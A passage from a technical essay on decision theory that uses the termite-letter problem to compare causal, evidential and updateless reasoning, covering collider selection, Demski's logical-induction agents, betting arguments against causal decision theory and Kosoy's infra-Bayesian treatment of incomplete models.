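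More letters of the same kind wouldn't help. *A Bayesian Explanation of Causal Models* describes a causal model as an ordinary hypothesis, which we can score with Bayes' theorem by how well it fits the data. To compare two models, we multiply their prior odds by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. For a round with a letter, both graphs can assign 99% to "paid, no termites", 1% to "refused, termites" and 0% to the other two combinations. The ratio is then 1 for every letter, so someone who starts out thinking the punishment graph is a hundred times less likely than the selection graph will still think so after 5,000 letters.

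The punishment graph gives those probabilities only if the owner pays 99% of the time. Anyone who knows that the coin is fair would expect about 2,500 refusals among 5,000 letters, but there were only 50. This doesn't yet refute the idea that refusing causes termites, but it shows that the rounds with letters are not a representative sample of all the rounds.

### Selecting on a common effect

Over all 10,000 rounds, the coin and the termites are uncorrelated. There are 50 infested houses after 5,000 heads and 50 after 5,000 tails. If the predictor had chosen 5,000 rounds at random, we would expect about 25 infested houses among 2,500 heads and 25 among 2,500 tails, which is still 1% each. The correlation appears only when we look at just two of the table's four cells.

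The same thing can happen when nobody chooses the cases on purpose. Stern mentions a real example from medicine in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke die less often than those whose mothers don't. Smoking is one of several causes of low birth weight, and some of the others are more dangerous, so a small baby whose mother smokes is less likely to have one of the more dangerous conditions. But if a pregnant woman expected a small baby, taking up smoking would not help it.

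In a causal graph, a common effect like birth weight is called a collider, because two arrows meet at it. Two independent causes usually become correlated among cases with the same value of the collider. Stern uses this to build a decision problem. On the planet where Muggsy lives, two separate genes make people short. One also inclines people to smoke, and the other also raises their risk of lung cancer. Smoking doesn't cause cancer there. Muggsy knows that he is short, doesn't know which gene he has, and would find smoking unpleasant. If he smokes, he is more likely to have the smoking gene, which would explain his height and make the cancer gene less likely. So a follower of EDT who feared cancer enough would smoke.

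Stern doesn't know of an earlier "colliding Newcomb problem" in the literature, but the termite letter is older and has the same structure. Muggsy's height corresponds to the letter, the smoking gene to the owner's disposition to pay, the cancer gene to the termites, and smoking to paying. Muggsy's case needs no predictor, so the reasoning that leads an EDT owner to pay doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing her decision.

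### Changing the answer

In each of the 4,950 rounds in which the owner paid, the coin landed heads, the predictor expected payment, the house was sound and a letter came. Intervening in one of these rounds to make her refuse cuts the arrow from the coin to her answer in the selection graph. Nothing else in the graph depends on her answer, so the prediction, the letter and the house stay as they were. She has then refused and has no termites, so the letter is false.

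In the 50 rounds where she refused, changing her answer to payment does not remove the termites. She would then have both paid and had termites, so the letter would again be false. The hypothesis that the letter is always true therefore holds in all 5,000 actual cases but fails in all 5,000 altered ones.

Here are the results of changing her answer on each view. The last row uses the logical counterfactual, so the prediction changes along with her answer:

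| | If she had refused the 4,950 letters she paid for | If she had paid for the 50 letters she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment graph | Termites, letter true, loses $1,000,000 | No termites, letter true, loses $1,000 |
| Selection graph, physical counterfactual | No termites, letter false, loses nothing | Termites, letter false, loses $1,001,000 |
| Selection graph, logical counterfactual | No termites, no letter, loses nothing | Termites, no letter, loses $1,000,000 |

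The regularity holds in the last row because no letter is sent, so there is no letter to be false. An FDT owner can therefore believe that the letter would be true whichever output she chose and, without contradiction, deny that refusing would give her termites.

Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, gives a formula that helps to explain why the 10,000 rounds can't confirm any of this directly. Call a variable exogenous if its value comes from outside the model, as the values of the coin and the termites do here. Let u stand for one combination of values for all the exogenous variables. Huber shows that intervening on an act amounts to conditioning on the act together with u, and then averaging over the possible values of u:

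P(outcome if we set the act to a) = sum over u of P(outcome | a, u) × P(u)

To apply this to refusing, we need to know what happened when the coin landed heads, the house was sound and she refused. She always pays after heads, so there are no such rounds and that term of the sum is undefined. Huber notes that one can then use the causal model itself. We delete the equation that makes her answer depend on the coin, set her answer to "refuse" and solve the remaining equations. This gives the second row of the table, but this result depends on the graph we assumed, and we can't check it against any of the 10,000 rounds.

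### Data that could separate the graphs

We can still test the graphs against other kinds of data, starting with the rounds in which no letter came. In 50 of those, the coin landed heads and the house had termites. She had not refused to pay in those rounds, so the punishment graph needs a second source of termites. If that source gives every house a 1% chance, about 50 of the 4,950 houses she paid for should have had termites too. None did, which would happen with a probability of less than one in a billion billion.

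Termite rates under different policies are also evidence that refusing doesn't cause termites. The rate is 1% whether an owner always pays or always refuses. If refusing were the cause, an owner who always paid would never have termites.

Someone who believes in punishment could still explain all these figures with a stranger story. In it, the predictor never checks for termites, and sends a letter in a random 99% of the rounds with heads and a random 1% of the rounds with tails. Termites then attack the house of every owner who refuses a letter, and of every owner who would have paid but didn't get one. This gives the same four cells as before, and 100 infested houses in 10,000 for any policy.

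This story is weak because it relies on a coincidence. The coin affects the termites in two ways that happen to cancel out, leaving the infestation rate at 1% after both heads and tails. Stern mentions a rule of thumb for such cases, the Causal Faithfulness Condition, under which variables are independent only where the graph requires them to be. The selection graph also has a coincidence when the coin is fair, since half of all infested houses and half of all sound ones get letters. Using a biased coin removes that coincidence but not the cancellation in this story.

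An inspector could settle the matter more simply by visiting the houses before any letters went out, because termites that were already there can't be the result of a later refusal.

The most direct test would be a coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee. Suppose it expected payment in half the rounds, sent letters on that basis, and only then did the owner toss a coin to choose her answer. There would again be 5,000 letters:

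| | Pays | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | 2,475 | 2,475 |
| Termites | 25 | 25 |

Half of the letters would be false, and 1% of the houses would have termites whether she paid or refused. On the punishment graph, all 2,500 houses where she refused would have termites.

A perfect predictor rules out this test because it foresees her answer even if she decides by tossing a coin. A randomised trial works because the random assignment affects the results only through the treatment. Here the assignment also affects which cases anyone sees. A drug trial would have the same flaw if the company read the assignments in advance and admitted only those patients assigned to treatment who were going to recover and those assigned to no treatment who were going to die.

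If an owner overlooked this and treated her coin tosses as interventions, she would calculate that the selection graph gives each refused house a 1% chance of termites. The probability that all 50 had them would then be 0.01⁵⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, so she would very confidently reject the selection graph, even though it is the true one. Halpern and colleagues give a rule for updating causal beliefs that treats each action as an intervention. Applying it to coin tosses that the predictor had foreseen would lead her to this mistake. An agent that learns only by trying both answers runs the same risk.

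The predictor's mistakes would provide some of the missing evidence if somebody recorded its forecasts. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, there would be about 50 rounds in which it sent a letter expecting payment and she refused, and about 4,900 in which it did the same and she paid. No house in either group would have termites, so refusing makes no difference when the forecast is held fixed. Without the record, we would see only that termites were in about half of the houses where she got a letter and refused to pay, and in almost none of those where she paid. A graph in which refusing causes termites half the time would also fit those observations.

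### Choosing with evidence about one's own answer

A letter is also evidence about what its recipient will do. If the owner opens one before looking at her coin, she should be 99% sure that it landed heads and that she is about to pay. Stern calls a choice "exotic" when the agent already has evidence about its outcome, and argues that such choices cause problems even for versions of CDT stated in terms of interventions.

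Whether the termite letter makes her choice exotic depends on what she is choosing. In CDT's graph she chooses an act, and the letter isn't an effect of it, so the usual method works. Of the 5,000 houses with letters, 50 have termites, so she uses a 1% chance of termites whether she pays or refuses, and she refuses. But if she is choosing a policy or the output of her decision procedure, as in FDT, the letter is an effect of her choice.

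Stern's clearest exotic case comes from Nevin Climenhaga. A burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random and break down its front door if the door is still standing. You look into an infallible crystal ball and see that your front door will be broken tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. If you do, your kick explains the broken door and the chance that your house is burgled is 1 in 1,000, but if you don't, a burglary there is quite likely.

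Kicking the door doesn't influence the burglar, so CDT should advise against it. But treating the kick as an intervention isn't enough to get that result, because the kick and the burglar are both possible causes of the broken door, and you have already taken the broken door into account. So kicking looks like protection against burglary.

Stern proposes that you update on an intervention that breaks the door, instead of on the fact that it will be broken. This cuts the arrows from the kick and the burglar to the door. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whatever you do, so you have no reason to kick the door and hurt your foot.

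Stern's method would also keep an FDT owner from paying when she gets the termite letter. She would pay if she set her output and then conditioned on the letter in the ordinary way. Under Stern's method, she would instead reason as if someone had put the letter in her mailbox regardless of her house or her answer. The chance of termites then stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses, so she refuses, as she would under updateless choice.

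The two methods give different advice about mechanical blackmail. An updateless agent refuses to pay, while an agent using Stern's method would treat the threat's arrival as an intervention, hold the running program fixed and pay. CDT also advises paying, and Stern's aim was to reproduce CDT's advice.

Stern asks the owner to reason as if the letter had nothing to do with termites, but not to believe it, since she knows that it does. On this view, someone makes a genuine choice only if, while deliberating, she treats the choice as independent of everything she already has evidence about. Stern finds a similar view in the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that "to us now what we do affects only the probability of the future".

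However, Bayesians normally update on the evidence they actually have, and Stern acknowledges that having to give this up might start a new argument against CDT. Stern takes no position on whether you should kick the door. A defender of EDT could say that the crystal ball and the letter both provide real information, and that a method designed to ignore part of it will naturally give the same answer as CDT.

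Huber tries to reconcile CDT with the rule that an agent should use all her evidence. On this view, an agent who performs an act often also knows that she is bringing it about herself, from outside the system she is modelling. If she conditions on that as well, she can follow EDT's rule and reach CDT's advice. This works well in the kitten example, but the coin-tossing owner has reason to doubt that she is acting from outside the system, because her coin is part of it and the predictor foresaw how it would land.

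### Counterfactuals that nobody can check

With a perfect predictor, nobody will ever see an owner get the letter, refuse to pay and have a sound house. Someone might therefore object that the owner shouldn't base her decision on what would have happened in that case. The dialogue *Newcomb University* makes a similar complaint about causal decision theory (CDT). Causey, who teaches CDT, shows a visitor some outlets that look and behave just like ordinary electrical outlets. Experts like Causey put their fingers in these outlets and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen keep their fingers out and avoid shocks. Causey recently learned that the outlets one floor up are ordinary ones, and so has stopped putting fingers in those.

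Suppose, similarly, that one termite letter comes from the predictor and another from a vandal who releases termites into the house of anyone who refuses to pay. Someone who saw only what followed each letter could find that, in both cases, owners who paid had sound houses and owners who refused had termites. Yet a CDT owner would pay the vandal and refuse the predictor. The objection is that no observation justifies treating them differently.

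Some observations do justify the hypothesis. The vandal's victims get termites only after they refuse to pay, whereas people who refuse the predictor already had termites before the letter came. Also, a policy of refusing leads to more infested houses only when the sender is a vandal. The owner can use these observations to check the causal graph from which she infers what would have happened in her own case, though she can't check that outcome directly.

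*Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives an example from electrical circuits where such checks are easy. A 1-volt supply drives a current of 1 milliamp through a 1,000-ohm resistor. A source that pushes 1 milliamp through the same resistor produces 1 volt across it. The readings are identical, but if we swap in a 2,000-ohm resistor, the current in the first circuit falls to half a milliamp, while the voltage in the second rises to 2 volts. An engineer would say that voltage causes current in the first circuit and current causes voltage in the second.

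One commenter objected that unless somebody actually swaps the resistor, this only supports one counterfactual with another. The reply was that counterfactuals do belong to our map of the world, not to the world itself, but that a map has to match the world to be useful, which limits which counterfactuals it can include. This seems a fair answer for the termite letter too. The inspections and policy comparisons rule out the punishment graph even though nobody can test each counterfactual separately.

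Another commenter wanted to give up counterfactuals altogether and ask only what will happen in a similar situation in the future. For the termite letter, there are two ways to ask this:

- What will I find the next time I get a letter and refuse? I will find termites.
- What will happen over the next 10,000 houses if I refuse every letter? Termites will be as common as if I always paid, and I will keep my money.

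Both questions are about the future, and neither contains a counterfactual. The first points toward paying and the second toward refusing. So the owner still has to decide which question matters, which restates the disagreement between EDT and its critics.

The right graph also matters in practice because conditions change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally across a large set of changes in conditions must have learned an approximate causal model. Suppose the predictor retires and an impostor starts sending the same letters at random. An owner who believes in the punishment graph will go on paying, because she thinks her answer is what matters. An owner who believes in the selection graph will realise, if she hears about the impostor, that the letters are no longer evidence about termites. The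 theorem gives an owner less reason to care about causes if she is certain she will only ever deal with the original predictor.

The objection does succeed against one detail. We couldn't learn from any observation of a perfect predictor whether a payer, had she refused, would have held a false letter (the physical counterfactual) or received no letter (the logical one). But she would have had no termites in either case, so we don't need to settle this for CDT and FDT to agree that she shouldn't pay.

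## What an agent learns by trying both acts

Suppose an owner tosses a coin to decide whether to pay, and treats each toss as an experiment. If the letters come from a perfect predictor, she will conclude that refusing causes termites. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, proved that a learning agent makes the same mistake in a mathematical model. The agent's rule for valuing acts was meant to implement CDT, which recommends refusing, but the agent learned to pay.

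### Logical induction

Demski's agent is a computer program, so when it is unsure what it will do, it is unsure about the result of a calculation. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows logically from any other statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require us to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of the statement it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to introduce a partial solution.

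Their solution, a logical inductor, assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities as a slow theorem-prover produces results. Each probability works like the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The prices must be set so that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the central theorem, that a computer can generate such prices with any theorem-prover.

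If no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the price of a share in "the nth digit is a 7" must settle near 10 cents. At 50 cents, a trader could get rich by selling a share for every digit. An inductor also learns to estimate its own current probabilities accurately. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes computing power and may take an extremely long time to reach good estimates. It also makes no decisions, so an agent that uses it needs a separate rule for choosing.

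### Two agents that explore

Demski examined two such rules, LICDT and LIEDT, which are attempts to build CDT and EDT on a logical inductor. Researchers at MIRI had discussed them since soon after logical induction was invented, mostly as a standard for better theories to beat. An agent using either rule faces a similar decision in each of many rounds and normally takes the act with the highest estimated value. In a small share ε of the rounds, it explores by taking the act it would least expect to take when exploring.

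Exploration keeps the probability of every act above zero, so LIEDT can always condition on each one. Exploration also has to be unpredictable, which Demski arranges with a sentence about itself: "The probability of this sentence is below ε." The agent explores whenever the sentence is true. If the inductor regularly priced the sentence below ε, it would be true each time, and traders could profit by buying it. If the price were regularly above ε, the sentence would be false, and they could profit by selling it. The price therefore stays close to ε, and the sentence is true in about a fraction ε of rounds, in a pattern that no fast program can predict.

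The agents differ in which rounds they learn from:

- LIEDT estimates the payoff given that it takes the act.
- LICDT estimates the payoff given that it takes the act while exploring.

LICDT's rule treats exploration like random assignment in a medical trial. If the agent takes an act for no particular reason, the act shouldn't share a cause with anything else, so anything correlated with it should be its effect. This works in the kitten example, where LICDT would find the same infection rate whether it petted the kitten or not. Both agents treat everything they have observed, including a letter, as given, so neither is updateless.

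### Why the causal agent pays

In Demski's version of the letter, a disaster has a probability of 0.01 and costs 2, while paying costs 1. A researcher who can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response follows the same rule as the sender of the termite letter.

LICDT looks only at exploratory rounds in which a letter came. In those rounds it lost 1 when it paid, because there was never a disaster, and 2 when it refused, because there always was. The inductor learns both figures, and from then on LICDT pays whenever it gets a letter and isn't exploring. With the termite figures, the losses would be $1,000 and $1,000,000, and it would pay for the same reason.

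The agent can't predict when it will explore, but the researcher can, and uses that prediction to decide when to send letters. So exploration has the same flaw as the owner's coin tosses, which couldn't distinguish the causal graphs because they also affected which rounds had letters.

Paying is expensive in the long run. If we ignore exploration, the average losses per round are:

- An agent that pays: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01
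- An agent that refuses: 0.01 × 2 = 0.02

LICDT loses about fifty times as much as it needs to. More experience won't correct this, because both of its estimates are accurate. It would discover its mistake only if it experimented with policies instead of acts and counted the rounds in which no letter came.

### Predictors who know more than the agent

Demski had earlier proposed a "law of logical causality", and he thinks LICDT's behaviour follows it. Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its own act if learning about the event would change the probability the agent gives to that act.

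A perfect predictor's forecast is such an event. The agent may know that it usually pays, but it doesn't know whether it is about to explore, and it could learn this from the forecast. Once it has a letter, it could also learn this from news of the disaster, since a letter and a disaster together mean that it will refuse. LICDT therefore treats the disaster as something it can prevent by paying. It can't learn that the disaster is independent of its answer, because refusal and disaster always go together in its experiments, and it assumes that nothing else could have influenced an exploratory act.

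A predictor who knows only as much as the agent has no such power over it. Demski shows this with a Newcomb problem in which the predictor consults the agent's own inductor. The probability that the predictor fills the opaque box equals the agent's estimated chance of taking one box. That probability is the same whichever act the agent then takes, so even LIEDT learns to take both boxes. If the predictor instead knows which act the agent will take, both agents take one box.

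Demski says, without giving a full proof, that the letter works the same way, with both agents paying a perfect predictor and refusing a fallible one. We can check this for a predictor who knows an owner's usual answer but can't foresee when she will explore. Her losses are then the same as in the ratification test when the predictor foresees only her decision. Refusing costs her $1,000 less whether she usually pays or refuses, so she learns to refuse.

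In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that such a program can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable if it estimates the value of each act. Paying this predictor isn't ratifiable, so a program of this kind couldn't settle on paying.

Under the textbook calculation for EDT, the owner should pay once the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time. This predictor is right at least 99% of the time if she explores in 1% of rounds, yet she still refuses. The calculation assumes that the predictor is equally likely to be wrong whatever she does, so her act is always evidence about the forecast. Here she already knows her usual answer, and the predictor is wrong only when she departs from it. Demski complains that comparisons of EDT and CDT often overlook this kind of self-knowledge. If a forecast relies on facts that the agent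 also knows, such as its own source code, the agent may learn nothing more about the forecast from its act.

However, these agents would not refuse every fallible predictor. With the termite figures, a predictor would need to foresee only slightly more than 9% of the owner's exploratory refusals to keep a habitual payer paying. More than 0.1% of the houses where she refused a letter would then have termites, and at that rate the expected damage exceeds the $1,000 demand.

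### Refusing for a bad reason

Demski later considered a slightly different exploration rule, under which an agent that is more than 1 − ε sure of what it will do must do something else. He found that both agents may then refuse to pay even a perfect predictor if disasters are much rarer than exploration, though "for an absolutely terrible reason".

Suppose the agent pays often. Because the disaster is so rare, nearly all its letters come in rounds when it is going to pay. It learns this, so getting a letter makes it more than 1 − ε sure that it will pay, and the rule then makes it refuse. It therefore can't keep paying often, and in most rounds the researcher predicts a refusal, finds that no disaster is coming, and sends nothing.

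How much this helps depends on ε. The table uses the 1% chance of termites and assumes that the agent's confidence in paying, once it has a letter, stays exactly at the limit of 1 − ε:

| ε | Share of rounds in which it would pay | Letters paid per 10,000 rounds | Letters refused per 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 9,007 | 9 |
| 1% | 50% | 4,950 | 50 |
| 10% | 8.3% | 825 | 92 |

The figures in the middle row match those for the owner who tossed a fair coin. In the last row, where exploration is ten times as common as termites, the agent makes only a twelfth as many payments as someone who always pays. But it pays in response to nine out of ten of the letters it gets, so anyone who saw only those letters would think it was a payer.

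The agent refuses because it is almost sure that it will pay, whether or not paying would protect the house. The same rule does harm in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the agent sees the million only when it is going to leave the $1,000 behind. After seeing the million often enough, the agent becomes too sure that it will leave the $1,000, so the rule makes it take both boxes. From then on, the predictor leaves the million out every time. Demski thinks other ways of exploring do only a little better.

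### Betting against CDT

Demski also has an argument against CDT that doesn't depend on how an agent learns. An agent's counterfactual expectation for an act is what it thinks would happen if it took the act. If this differs from the agent's expectation conditional on taking the act, a bookmaker who knows both expectations can offer the agent a pair of trades that leave it with less money.

An owner who follows CDT has received a letter from a perfect predictor. She is 99% sure that she will refuse, so she is 99% sure that she has termites. By her causal calculation, refusing has an expected loss of $990,000. But conditional on refusing, she is certain to have termites and lose $1,000,000.

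Before she decides, the bookmaker sells her a contract for $2. The contract is void if she pays the predictor. If she refuses, he pays her the amount by which her loss exceeds $990,000, or she pays him the amount by which it falls short.

| | What she gets from the contract | Probability before she decides | Probability when she considers refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses and has termites | $10,000 | 99% | 99% |
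| She refuses and has no termites | −$990,000 | 0% | 1% |
| She pays | $0 | 1% | 0% |
| Expected value of the contract | | $9,900 | $0 |

The contract looks like a bargain at $2, so she buys it. While she is deciding whether to pay, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for $1. If she is going to pay, the contract is worthless. If she is going to refuse, she calculates using CDT that it is worth nothing on average. So she sells it whichever act she chooses, and loses $1. If she then refuses, she also gives up $10,000 that she was certain to collect.

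If her probability of refusing is r, the contract is worth r × (1 − r) × $1,000,000 to her before she decides. This is $250,000 if she thinks she is equally likely to pay or refuse, and zero if she is certain what she will do. A follower of CDT who knows that she will refuse is therefore safe. Demski accepts this limit but points out that real agents are seldom certain of their own acts, and that decision theories should give uncertain agents good advice.

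Some of Demski's readers objected to other steps. One argued that CDT is a theory of how to act, not what to believe, so the owner needn't change her estimate of the contract while deciding. Demski replied that selling the contract is part of the decision, so an agent following CDT has to value the contract by the same causal calculation. Another reader considered an agent that departs from its best act only by accident. It would sell back the contract only when it took its best act as intended. A contract about some other act is worthless in that case, so selling it loses nothing. Demski agreed that this agent avoids the loss, but said CDT would still recommend a losing trade.

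A more serious problem is that a far-sighted owner might foresee that she will sell the contract at a loss, and so never buy it. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) raises this problem for a similar scheme and gives a case that avoids it. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy at most one. The seller has already put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

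The buyer can't now affect what is in the boxes. At least one of them must have at least a 50% chance of holding $3, since at most one can be the box she expected him to take. Under CDT, he should therefore buy a box, for an expected gain of at least $0.50. But whichever box he buys will hold $3 only 25% of the time, so he loses $0.25 on average. Suppose that the day before, the seller offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will otherwise buy a box the next day and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays. He is then certain to lose $0.20, when he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

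Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several defences of CDT. One is that a buyer who follows CDT could be unpredictable, but the seller can adjust the sum in the boxes to profit from any predictive accuracy above 50%. Choosing by coin toss would help the buyer only if the seller couldn't tell he was doing it, because otherwise she could leave the boxes empty whenever he did. A defender could also say that such cases are irrelevant, or that the loss is acceptable.

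### What the bets imply for the letter

These bets exploit the causal reasoning behind the owner's refusal, but they don't show that she should pay. If she accepts Demski's argument and isn't certain what she will do, she has to make her causal estimates match her conditional ones. She would then pay after receiving the letter, as EDT advises. To keep refusing, she needs a reason that doesn't assume the chance of termites is the same whether or not she pays, and updateless choice provides one.

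Demski puts the termite letter among the problems that call for updateless choice. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he separates these problems from others, such as the ordinary Newcomb problem, that he hopes a theory of counterfactuals can solve. He had also shown that an agent using EDT keeps to its earlier plans when payoffs depend only on what it actually does. In the termite problem, though, the predictor responds to what an owner would do if a letter came. A follower of CDT can fairly reply that an EDT agent abandons its earlier plan here.

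Demski also does not conclude that agents should simply follow EDT. His reason is a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason, such as exploration. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10 and staying put is worth 0. The agent reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only when exploring, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing would lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It never crosses, although it would have been safe if it had crossed because it expected to gain.

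Demski's proposed solution is an agent whose counterfactual expectations come to match its conditional ones in practice but aren't calculated from them. Such an agent could still expect a safe crossing while supposing that there was a proof against it, so the argument would fail. He had not worked out how to build one.

An agent may not learn the right counterfactuals from experience. Demski considers a Newcomb problem with prizes of 1 and 10 and a perfect predictor, where the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. On the physical hypothesis, taking one box is worth 5 and taking both is worth 6. On the logical hypothesis, the values are 10 and 1. The agent takes one box and gets 10, as the logical hypothesis predicted. But if it mostly believes the physical hypothesis, it will conclude that it would have got 11 by taking both. Nothing it observes can correct this, and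 traders in its inductor that bet on the logical hypothesis's value of 1 for taking both probably lose their money.

The logical hypothesis would do better if the inductor refunded bets about acts the agent didn't take, since only its successful predictions would then count. But refunds would not help an owner who chooses after the letter arrives. Bets about refusing would be settled only in rounds when she refused a letter, and she had termites in every one of those rounds. So a rule under which she learned to take one box would also lead her to pay.

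*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes that an agent run its inductor only briefly, then choose a policy for using whatever it works out later. This solves several problems that seem to need updateless choice, though according to the article it may give little insight into why such choice is right. The article leaves open how long the inductor should run. An agent that stops it too early may choose a policy before understanding the problem, and one that stops it too late may already have worked out facts it needed to set aside.

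## Choosing with an incomplete model

The calculations so far have assumed that the owner has a probability for everything that matters, including a 1% chance of termites. A real owner might know that the letters are true without knowing how common termites are or how the predictor forecasts her answer. An incomplete model is a hypothesis that constrains some features of the world and gives no probabilities for the rest. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed a decision theory for agents with incomplete models, and under it the owner refuses to pay.

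### Why a hypothesis may be incomplete

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each giving a probability to every possible course of events, and gains confidence in those that predict well. If one of the hypotheses is true, the learner's predictions will become accurate. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy argued that in practice none of them is true, because the world is more complex than any hypothesis an agent could work with. In that case, there is no general guarantee about what the agent will come to believe.

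An agent can't have a complete hypothesis even about itself. It has to compute what follows from each hypothesis it considers, so each one must be simpler than the agent. Similarly, if a predictor can work out everything the owner will do, she can't work out everything the predictor will do, because she could then find out its forecast and do the opposite. Kosoy therefore treats problems with predictors as a special case of problems where the world is too complex for the agent to describe in full.

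Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits. An agent might suspect that every even-numbered bit is 0 and have no idea about the others. Giving each odd-numbered bit a 50% chance of being 0 wouldn't express that ignorance, since it amounts to a confident prediction that about half of them will be 0. Any other single distribution would also commit the agent to some prediction about the odd-numbered bits.

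### Sets of distributions

The agent can instead use the set of all probability distributions under which the even bits are 0. Some of these make the odd bits random, some make them all 1, and some make them follow a pattern that no computer could calculate. For a single uncertain event, the set is a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Kosoy requires the set to be convex, which means it contains every mixture of its members.

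The idea is much older than Kosoy's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a long line of such models. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote a standard treatment in 1980, and the statistician Peter Walley wrote another in 1991. Kosoy's contribution was to connect these sets with learning theory.

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) proves that a forecaster can learn from a list of such sets. If the true distribution belongs to one of the sets, the forecasts almost surely come to satisfy that set's constraints. The proof uses imaginary gamblers, much like the traders in a logical inductor. Each set has gamblers whose bets are sure to make money if the set contains the true distribution. In the example, one of them could bet on 0 at every even position and would keep winning until the forecaster put the probability of 0 there close to 100%.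 No gambler for this set bets on the odd bits, so the forecaster can assign any probabilities to those.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) extends the result to an idealised predictor not designed for incomplete models. The paper considers constraints that keep a probability within a computable range, and shows that the predictor's total error depends on the length of the range's description. In one example, a program that has to label a stream of inputs may learn the correct rule even if an opponent chooses the inputs and nobody could predict the next one.

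### The best worst case

To make a decision, an agent also needs a way to compare acts when its model allows many distributions. The usual proposal is to look at the worst one. For each policy, the agent finds the highest expected loss that any distribution in the set allows, and then chooses the policy for which this figure is lowest:

worst expected loss of policy π = max over μ in M of E(loss | μ, π)

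Here M is the set and μ is one of its members. This kind of uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, to distinguish it from uncertainty with probabilities.

Suppose the owner knows that the chance of termites is between 0% and 1%, and a company offers her complete protection for $9,000. Her worst expected loss without it is $10,000, so she buys it. If she had averaged over the range instead, she might have used a 0.5% chance, calculated an expected loss of $5,000, and declined the offer.

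Kosoy's main argument against averaging is that an average is a single distribution, so it commits the agent to definite predictions about things she can't predict. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy adds that when the set has infinitely many dimensions, it isn't clear how to average it. Neither point matters much for a single termite rate, where averaging is easy and a wrong guess does little harm. They matter more when the unknown part of the world includes someone forecasting the agent.

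In 2020, Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, turned these ideas into a general theory called infra-Bayesianism. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* traces the theory to Kosoy's earlier posts about incomplete models. An infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to a list of incomplete models, as a Bayesian does with complete ones. It considers the worst case only within each model.

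In a discussion of the post *belief functions and decision theory*, one of the theory's developers explains that each model on the agent's list describes a property the world may have. If the agent can learn these models and the world has one of the properties, the agent will eventually do at least as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing about that property from the start. This guarantee can be weak. For example, an agent that can bet only on the odd bits of a sequence gains nothing from knowing that the even bits are 0.

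### The letter with partial knowledge

Suppose first that the owner knows only that a letter comes exactly when it would be true. Once she has a letter, in the worst case she loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays.

Before a letter comes, the rule gives her no guidance, because she could have termites and lose $1,000,000 under either policy. If she has termites, she gets a letter only if she is a refuser.

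Now suppose she also knows that the chance of termites is at most 1%, whatever her policy. This is enough for the rule to favour refusing:

| What she knows | When she chooses | Worst expected loss if she pays | Worst expected loss if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter is true | After it arrives | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The letter is true | Before it arrives | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
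| The letter is true, and termites have at most a 1% chance | Before it arrives | $10,990 | $10,000 |

In the last row, the worst distribution for both policies makes the chance exactly 1%, so the figures match those for an owner who knew the true rate. She can choose without knowing that rate, because if the upper limit is t instead of 1%, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − t), so she refuses whenever the limit is below 100%.

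The condition "whatever her policy" is essential because it excludes the hypothesis that refusing causes termites. She can't infer that condition from the truth of the letters, since "the letter is always true" fails when someone intervenes on her answer. She needs other evidence, such as an inspection before the letters go out.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

The last row shows what she should plan before the letter comes. When it comes, the obvious way to update is to condition every distribution in the set on the letter. Each distribution that allows for a letter then gives a 0% chance of termites if she pays and a 100% chance if she refuses. This puts her back in the first row, so she pays.

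Kosoy and Appel knew that updating each distribution separately can make an agent abandon its own plans. The agent could avoid this by choosing a policy at the start and never updating, but they wanted an update rule that would give the same result. Under their rule, the agent keeps a record of the losses in situations it has ruled out.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a simple version of the rule. Each member of the set is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. Its value for a quantity f, such as the agent's loss, is:

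λ × E(f | μ) + b

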